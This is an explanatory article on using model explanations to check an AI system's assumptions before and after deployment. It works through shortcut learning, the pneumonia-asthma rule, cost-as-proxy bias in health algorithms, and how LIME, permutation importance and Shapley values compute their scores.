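# Using model explanations to check an AI system's assumptions before and after deployment

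## What models, explanations and assumptions are

An explanation of an AI model is any output meant to show why the model behaves as it does. It may be a set of scores for the parts of an input, an altered input that would have led to a different result, or a description of the computation inside the model. People who build, buy or audit AI systems use explanations to check whether a system gives good answers for reasons that will still hold once it is in use. A technical specification from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2025), defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour, and covers it from design and validation to deployment and monitoring. A late draft, *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the objectives.

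A system's assumptions are the things that must be true of the world for its reasons to be right. Some concern the rule that a model has learned, for example that a cue will stay linked to the outcome. Others concern the work around the model, for example that the labels measure what people think they measure.

### Why a good test score leaves assumptions unchecked

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a category or a risk score. Developers choose a large family of candidate functions, and a training program searches that family for one that reproduces the known answers in a collection of examples, the *training data*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual check. Developers hold back a random set of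 examples, the *test data*, from the search and measure the model's error on them afterwards. A low error supports only a claim about the model's average performance on further data from the same source. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the AI Act's definitions, also distinguishes the two kinds of data. Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data are used to evaluate its performance independently. *Deployment* is the release of the model into use, on inputs that nobody has selected or labelled beforehand.

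Suppose a fruit importer wants a model to identify spoiled crates from photographs. Warehouse staff photograph crates that smell bad with a flash and the rest in daylight. The importer tests the model on 2,000 of these photographs, half of spoiled crates and half of sound ones. Glare from the flash appears in 960 of the spoiled photographs and 40 of the sound ones, so a rule that labels a crate spoiled whenever there is glare is right 1,920 times out of 2,000, or 96%. A rule based on visible mould also scores 96%, because it is wrong for 4% of spoiled crates, where the mould is hidden, and 4% of sound ones, where bruises look like mould. The importer then installs the model in a second warehouse, where staff use a flash for every crate and one crate in ten is spoiled. There, the mould rule is still right 96% of the time, but the glare rule labels every crate spoiled and is right only 10%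 of the time.

The test score did not reveal the problem, and a test set ten times larger would not have revealed it either, because its photographs would have been taken at the same bench.

Glare in this example is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star lay in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It did very well on test pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between position and category, it did no better than random guessing,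 because it had learned to use position. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Training data can favour a shortcut, or it can fit several rules equally well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the picture lacked, in which case the best-scoring rule had to use it. Their own experiments concern the second case, where many rules score equally well and training arbitrarily settles on one. They trained models for medical imaging, language, health records and other tasks several times, changing only incidental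 details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Scores on ordinary test data stayed level, but results on specially designed stress tests varied between copies. Checking one copy's assumptions is therefore not enough to know those of a retrained copy.

The importer could have caught the glare rule by testing the model on flash photographs of sound crates, but only after someone had thought of the flash. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a high score on such shifted data can be accidental, with the model still relying on hidden assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, makes the more general point that two models may produce the same outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Tests of behaviour alone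 may not distinguish them until the brittle one fails in use. An explanation might reveal that the flash matters even if nobody had guessed it.

### Kinds of explanation

In the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation can express a *rationale*, which reports what affected the system's decision, or a *justification*, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. For example, mould on the fruit would justify rejecting a crate even if the model had responded to glare. An evaluator who is checking assumptions therefore needs the rationale.

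*Attributions* give each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, an applicant's age) a score for its contribution to a prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that covers patches of a photograph with grey squares and records how much the output changes. The *Shapley value*, an attribution from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. For the importer's model, a map of these scores might show high values on the mould or the glare.

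A *counterfactual explanation* is a minimally changed input that would have received a different prediction. An example is the same photograph without the glare, if the model then answers "sound". The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The scorecard predicts no new arrest for a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, but would have predicted one if she were 23 or had eleven prior arrests. One prediction can have many counterfactuals, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists methods that produce several different ones at once or make only feasible changes.

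Other explanations trace a prediction back to the training data. *Influential training examples* are those whose removal would most change the prediction. The direct way to find them is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but Zhang and colleagues identify all that retraining as the main drawback. A technique called influence functions estimates the effect without retraining. If the importer's model rejected a sound crate, the most influential examples might be flash photographs of different fruit.

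*Concept-based explanations* explain a model's predictions using concepts that a person can name, instead of individual pixels or words. One method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts from examples of a concept that the evaluator has chosen, such as photographs with glare. The evaluator trains a simple classifier to recognise the concept in the model's internal activity, then measures how sensitive a prediction is to that concept. The evaluator must therefore think of glare before TCAV can test for it. Newer methods, which Barez and colleagues survey, try to discover concepts from the model's activity instead.

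*Analyses of internal workings* are attempts to establish which parts of a network compute what, and how those parts produce its behaviour. Researchers call the most demanding form mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues reserve that name for work in which researchers manipulate a model's internals to support causal claims, and they warn that the results take substantial resources to obtain and are often incomplete.

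Some models, called *models readable by design*, need no separate explanation because people can read them. The scorecard in *Explainability* has five factors, based on age at release, the number of prior arrests and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour. It is about as accurate as commercial tools for the same task. Developers are now attempting this with far larger systems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a language model whose users can trace a passage of output to words in the prompt, to internal concepts and to similar passages in the training data.

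Finally, a language model can produce a *self-explanation*, its own written account of how it reached an answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain and to read. But *Vision* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites multiple studies in which written reasoning was not necessarily a faithful explanation of the model's underlying computation.

### One prediction or the whole model

ISO/IEC calls an explanation *local* if it describes how a model made a single prediction and *global* if it describes how the model makes predictions in general. A counterfactual for one crate is local, and a readable scorecard is global. For an opaque model, an evaluator can get a rough global explanation by shuffling one feature's values among the test cases and measuring how much accuracy falls. *Explainability* gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts reoffending, in which shuffling sex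 barely affects accuracy, shuffling age lowers it somewhat, and shuffling the number of prior arrests lowers it much more.

Each view can miss what the other shows. A heat map that marks the glare on one crate doesn't show whether glare matters for the other 1,999, and an average over all 2,000 can hide a fault that affects thirty of them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and intervention

Auditors who cannot see inside a commercial model sometimes train a simple, readable model to imitate its predictions, and then inspect the imitation. *Explainability* warns that the imitation may rely on a person's sex even though the original never used it. Such an explanation lacks *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. *Plausibility* is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards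 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that the confusion is dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation may take the explanation for the model's real reasoning, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

An explanation can help its users without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They also doubt that any method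 will be faithful in every case, and propose asking how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Models that are supposedly readable by design have to pass the same tests.

An explanation that looks wrong can be the most valuable kind for someone checking assumptions. A heat map centred on the glare would look absurd to a fruit inspector, but if it is faithful, it reveals a fault in the model, which is relying on the glare to make its decision.

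The evaluator can test whether the explanation is faithful with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input, a model component or the training data to see whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The importer could paint out the glare without changing the fruit. *Vision* proposes the same test for written explanations, which is to change the factors that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Researchers also often train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. As Barez and colleagues explain, a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from that activity. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by altering the activity and checking how the output changes.

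### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

People used explanations to find errors in AI systems well before they had to deal with opaque neural networks. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford developed MYCIN to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It was an *expert system*, a program that reasons from rules written by people. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added. The command displayed the rule under consideration in program code, and the team realised that physicians could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis then extended it so that users could ask WHY repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to its goal, or HOW to follow it down through its branches.

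Davis also wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, that let a medical expert use the explanations to trace an error and correct it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975, in which MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes of a patient's bloodstream infection. The expert objected that the list should have included two other bacteria and not *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, which applied only if the organism's broader category was unknown. The expert replied that MYCIN should have been able to determine the category. TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that might have established it and marked the condition on which each had failed. One of these rules covered only infections acquired in hospital. The expert judged both rules correct and decided that a rule was missing.

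After the expert typed in the rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with similar rules, found that most of them also had a condition about where the organism had entered the body, and offered to add one. The expert agreed, and TEIRESIAS reran the case. The results now included the two missing bacteria and no longer included *Pseudomonas*.

Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, so the session shows how the procedure works but not how often it would find faults that nobody had planted. Davis also states that he assumed the part of MYCIN that applied the rules was free of errors, and only the rules needed correcting.

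Unlike explanations of a neural network, MYCIN's explanations were translations of the rules the program had applied, so there was little doubt about their faithfulness. The team still found them inadequate, because MYCIN had no record of the mechanisms that explained why a rule's conclusion followed from its premises. A physician could see which rule had produced the advice but had to know the medicine to judge whether the rule was sound. *Explainability* finds the same limit in explanations of learned models, which show how a model used its inputs but not why the model is right. An explanation of a learned model may also misreport the rule the model applied.

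## Assumptions in the model and assumptions in the process around it

A *model assumption* is something that must hold for the rule a model has learned to be sound. A *process assumption* is something that must hold in the work around the model, from collecting the data to making a decision based on the output. The fruit importer relied on a false model assumption, that glare would stay linked to spoilage, and a false process assumption, that staff had photographed good and bad crates in the same way. To learn why the spoiled crates had glare, the importer would have had to ask the staff. Even a faithful explanation of the model could not have shown this, because the model contained no record of how the staff worked.

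### Model assumptions

Anyone who relies on a model assumes that its features are relevant to the outcome. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply ideas about validity from the social sciences to predictive models. They argue that a feature with no plausible causal path to the outcome puts a model's validity in doubt, as in attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The path can be indirect. For example, race is a well-established risk factor for death from COVID-19, and one plausible path is through access to health care.

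A relevant feature can still have an effect of the wrong direction or shape. Such errors are easiest to see in a model that people can read, like the one that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Its prediction is a sum of separate terms:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature (such as age), and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A term of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

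The curve for age is flat up to 50 and rises steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, since it can change people's activity, insurance and readiness to seek care. They are less sure about the second, which may be an artefact. The curve also drops above 100, probably because the data include so few people that old. A physician who expects risk to rise steadily with age can see where the model departs from that expectation and decide whether the departure is believable.

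Leaving out the terms for pairs of features builds in the assumption that no feature changes the effect of another. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among cancer patients the youngest have the highest risk. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

Assumptions about missing values are easy to overlook. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model treated all rates from 40 to 120 alike, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered 0 for every patient whose rate fell within it. The model is therefore sound only where 0 has the same meaning. If another hospital entered the true rates, most predictions would depend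 on a part of the curve that no data supports.

Stability is the assumption that a feature will keep predicting the outcome as it did in the training data. Shortcuts in image classifiers violate this assumption, as would a missed loan payment that predicted default in a recession but not in a recovery.

### Process assumptions

The label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what people want to know. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, call what a system claims to predict its *target* and a measurable variable used in its place a *proxy*. Developers who want to predict reoffending, for example, often use re-arrest as a proxy because nobody can observe all crime. Coston and colleagues point out that a model may predict re-arrest accurately but crime badly, since arrest rates differ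 by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A label's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Adebamowo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis code that means different things in different hospitals or periods.

A lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved, and a court learns who is re-arrested only among the defendants it released. Developers commonly assume that these cases represent all applicants or defendants when they train and test a model. Coston and colleagues cite a lending study in which disparities in a model's predictions were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

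The treatment or policy in force can change the outcomes. Staff on a child-welfare hotline, for instance, want to know what will happen to a child if nobody investigates. But their records include families that the agency investigated, some of which did well because they received help. A model that ignores this effect will rate similar families as low-risk, and staff who follow it will turn away the families most likely to benefit from an investigation.

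Assumptions also enter through the data pipeline, the steps that turn events into the columns a model receives. Researchers have long practised on a set of 1,000 German loans from the 1970s. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, the widely used file had "severe errors in the coding information", the key to what each number stands for. Even in the corrected version, one code covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from that code. An attribution for a model trained on the older file could give a column the right score and still mislead its reader, because the category would have the wrong name.

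The people an organisation uses the model on must also resemble the people in the data. A lender that moves a loan-default model from one country to another cannot count on this. Finally, people have to use the output as the designers expected. Designers may count on doctors to overrule bad scores, for example, or build a score for one decision and find that managers use it for another.

These faults can combine, so checking each in isolation is risky. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses causal diagrams to examine how label errors interact with the selection of cases, the effects of decisions and unrecorded factors.

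### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The pneumonia model had a history. In the mid-1990s, a large project across several institutions tested machine learning on problems in health care. One task was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

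The project also tried a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. In slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

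The rule could be both correct and dangerous. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, and that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk is correct for the patients in the data. But if a hospital sent low-risk patients home, its asthmatic patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk to 5%, and a quarter of them would die.

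So the model had described its data correctly, and the false assumption was in the process around it. Anyone who used the predictions to decide on admission was assuming that patients' risk of death would stay the same if the hospitals' treatment policy changed.

The 2015 model, trained and tested on 14,199 patients, learned the same pattern. The asthma term is easy to find in the model, but it does not explain why asthmatic patients survived more often. None of the model's 46 features records how intensively staff treated a patient, so finding the reason required knowledge of hospital practice. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents software for editing models of this kind, offers earlier and more intensive care only as a possible reason.

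The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but want further investigation before anyone edits those terms. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain, so nobody noticed that pattern at the time, although the neural networks had probably learned it. The missed pattern supports the project's decision to use logistic regression instead. The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma but rejected them because it could not tell what else needed correcting.

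A user of the readable model can delete the asthma term, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* uses deletion and describes it as a conservative edit, since the true risk may be above average. The data cannot supply the right value. Measuring it would require withholding intensive care from asthmatic patients, which Caruana rules out as unethical.

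Whether the model needs the repair depends on its use. In later slides, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the recorded deaths provide that information.

### Health costs and the need for care

The asthma term looked wrong to anyone with medical knowledge, so people investigated it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case with no such clue. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and primary-care appointments. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

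The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims data, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The health system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not compute attributions for the algorithm, but faithful ones would probably have given high scores to diabetes, heart failure, repeated hospital stays and high past costs. These all predict cost, and they are also sensible reasons to expect that a patient will need help. Race would have had no score, because it was not an input. A reviewer could have checked the attributions for every patient and found nothing to object to.

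Checking the predictions against the label would have been just as reassuring, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with health data that were not used as the label. From electronic health records, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions and collected measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. They also had hospital records of self-reported race for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same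 score.

The algorithm was right about costs, but cost was a poor proxy for need because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To account for this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues had to draw on other research, which points to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

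They then tested the label directly by training three new models that differed only in their label. Among the top 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The label must therefore have caused the difference.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

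The study also tested the assumption that doctors using the scores would make up for faults in them. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 26.9%.

Less data may be enough to find such faults. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity, which compares possible labels. With a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, the tool identified which of the three labels would lead to the least bias. Someone still had to think of chronic conditions as an alternative to cost and obtain the records.

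### Why outside knowledge is necessary

In both cases, people had to look beyond the model to find out what was wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable. It considers scientists who explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. They can check that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses any information about how the phenomenon works. Even if the model and the explanation pass perfectly, the scientists have only an exact description of a model that predicts well, and that model may work quite differently from the phenomenon.

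*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) derives a similar limit from probability. Let o stand for everything on record about a case and z for something that is not on record. A full account of the situation combines p(o), the frequency of each set of recorded facts, with q(z | o), the probability of z given those facts:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing the right-hand side over all values of z gives p(o) for any q. In the pneumonia data, let z be whether a patient received intensive care. One choice of q implies that nearly all asthmatic patients received intensive care, and another implies that they received it no more often than other patients. Both fit the recorded deaths equally well, so accuracy on those deaths can't be used to choose between them. That choice requires a justified assumption or new evidence, such as the hospitals' admission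 records.

Counterfactual explanations have the same limit. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains that their assumptions concern the predictive model, while causal inference depends on assumptions about the process that generated the data. A counterfactual explanation may correctly show that a lender's model would have approved an applicant if they had missed one payment instead of three, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

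Researchers often ignore this limit. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, or LIME, which imitates a model around one prediction with a simpler model. About 42.5% of the studies treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. Wang and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated data with known relationships. The explanations were often right about the direction and relative strength of effects, but some were far off even when the model predicted accurately. Among properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Equally accurate models could also produce different explanations, and such disagreement was a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues conclude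 that people should use explanations to propose hypotheses, then test them by other means.

Oh and Jin accept that a phenomenon can be predicted without knowing how it works. Caruana's insurer can therefore rely on the asthma pattern as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients the same way. The hospital needs to know why the pattern occurs, because it intends to change the treatment.

### Writing an assumption so that it can fail

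An explanation is a more useful check if someone writes down beforehand what it should show. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires every explanation to include a hypothesis about what part of a model does and evidence for that hypothesis. By this standard, a set of attributions is at most evidence, because it contains no hypothesis. The paper's hypotheses concern only the model, and it acknowledges that a fully explainable model can be wrong about the world. A check on a system's assumptions therefore needs a written entry with four parts: the assumption, what the explanation should show if the assumption is true, what it should show if the assumption is false, and a follow-up test that uses evidence from outside the model.

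An assumption has to be stated specifically enough that a result could contradict it, as in "Two missed payments raise the predicted odds of default by at least half, other things being equal." A statement like "The model uses credit history appropriately" is useless because it is too vague for any result to contradict.

Coston and colleagues sketch questions that can help people find assumptions worth writing down. One is what staff would ask an oracle that knew the future. On a child-welfare hotline, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm within a year. Staff then ask what the data contain instead, and for whom that is likely to differ from what they want to know. The hotline's data might show only whether someone reported the family again, which is more likely for poor families and families of colour at the same level of harm. Staff also have to say when the outcome is observed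 and whether their own decision affects it.

Suppose a lender has 12,000 past loans, all of which loan officers approved individually, and wants to train a model that will decide on applications automatically. The question of how cases entered the data raises a worry. Officers may have approved people with missed payments only when something else about them was reassuring. The lender once offered a small loan to everyone who applied, and on that product two or more missed payments multiplied the odds of default by about 1.5. The new model is a sum of terms in log odds, like the pneumonia model, so the matching value is about +0.4. The lender writes this entry before it looks at the model:

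| Part of the entry | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Statement | Approved applicants with two or more missed payments default as often as refused applicants with the same recorded details would have done. |
| If true, the explanation should show | A term for two or more missed payments of about +0.4 or higher. |
| If false, the explanation should show | A term well below +0.4, and perhaps below zero. |
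| Follow-up test | Read the loan files for reassuring facts that the training data leave out. Then lend to a small random sample of applicants who have missed payments and lack those reassurances, with a cap on losses, and compare their defaults with the predictions. |

Suppose the term is −0.2, so that missed payments seem to lower the odds of default by about 18%. The lender reads the files and finds that 540 of the 600 borrowers with missed payments had a guarantor, compared with 5% of the other borrowers. The training data had no column for guarantors. As with asthma, the model has described the past correctly. But if the lender used the model to approve people with missed payments and no guarantor, it would be making a type of loan for which it has only 60 examples. The lender could add the missing column and keep asking for guarantors, or use the random sample to learn how loans to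 people with missed payments turn out without a guarantor.

A term of +0.5 would not have proved the statement true. The real effect among the new applicants might be +1.0, and the officers' choices might have halved it. The lender should therefore read the files whatever the explanation shows.

If lending at random is too expensive, Coston and colleagues describe other ways to estimate how the model would do on all applicants. Statistical methods can use the application details of the people the lender refused, provided that the lender recorded everything that affected both approval and repayment. The missing guarantors violate that condition. The lender could also use something that affected approval but not repayment. If applications reached strict and lenient officers at random, the difference in strictness would work, as long as the strict officers had not also asked for more guarantors.

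## What explanation methods compute and what they take for granted

The lender could read the term for missed payments directly from its model. If it had instead trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees and has no such term, it would have to compute an explanation, and the result would depend on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between attribution methods to choices that users rarely see, and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. The most important choice is usually what to substitute for a feature to see what happens without it, since most models cannot run on an incomplete input.

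For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at some twenty organisations. Attributions were by far the most common kind of explanation these organisations used, and Shapley values were the most common attributions.

### Partial dependence and permutation importance

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for missed payments, the lender takes all 12,000 loan records, sets the number of missed payments to zero in every record, runs the model and averages the predictions. It then does the same with one missed payment, two, and so on. For feature j and value v, with N records and a model f:

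PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The lender can use the plot to test an assumption about the direction or shape of an effect, such as its expectation that missed payments raise the risk of default. Because an average can hide opposite effects in different groups, analysts sometimes also draw a separate curve for each record.

*Permutation importance* is the increase in error from shuffling one feature's values among the records:

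importance of j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the real data

Permutation importance can test the assumption that a model ignores an input it should ignore, such as a customer's record number. If the model doesn't use that column, shuffling it doesn't change the predictions, so its importance is exactly zero.

Both computations treat the feature as independent of all the others, but in the lender's data it is not. Most borrowers with missed payments had a guarantor, and few of the others did. Once the lender has added a column for guarantors, setting missed payments to two in every record produces 10,890 records of borrowers with missed payments and no guarantor. The model was trained on only 60 real borrowers of this kind, so about nine tenths of the average comes from poorly supported predictions.

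In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured how such guesses affect importance scores. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew the right ranking. The first five features all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all produced the right order. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models kept the right order, but the forests and neural networks ranked both features above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The shuffling had paired high values of feature 1 with low values of feature 2, a combination almost absent from the training data, and the forests and neural networks predicted poorly there.

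A feature with no effect on the outcome can also appear important in this way. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that if such a feature is correlated with others, its score does not shrink to zero, no matter how large the test set is.

One remedy is to replace a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the rest of the record. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct scores for Hooker and Mentch's simulation under this rule. Feature 1 scores 0.167 when it is independent of feature 2 but only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, although its weight is 1 in both cases. The score drops because it now measures only what feature 1 adds once feature 2 is known. This is useful for deciding whether to drop feature 1, but it could mislead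 someone checking whether the model uses it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a model around a single prediction. For a text classifier, the steps are:

1. List the words in the document.
2. Make several thousand copies, delete a random selection of words from each, and run the classifier on every copy.
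3. Give each copy a weight that is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Select a few words, say ten, and fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's outputs from the presence or absence of those words.

The fitted formula g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the classifier's output for it and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is its weight. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

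LIME can test whether a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The method assumes that a linear formula can imitate the model near the input, that σ defines a sensible neighbourhood, and that the evaluator has divided the input into the right parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. A poor fit is a clear warning, but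 a good fit is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the copies are texts with words removed at random and the model may treat real texts differently.

### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's earnings fairly when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. In an explanation, the features are the team and the prediction is the earnings. With n features, the score of feature i is

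φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in the expected prediction when i is also known. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

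*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version. It proved that only Shapley values have three desirable properties at once. One is that a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. But the proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), and there are two common ways to fill in the absent features. *Marginal* Shapley values use values from other records, whatever the known features are, while *conditional* Shapley values use only values that fit the known features. For instance, if a patient's weight is known, the conditional version fills in only a body mass index that is plausible for that weight.

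A small example shows how much depends on this. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂ completely. Both features average zero, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and the case to explain is (1, 1). The expected predictions are:

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version then sets x₁ to its average, zero, while the conditional version sets it to 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1.

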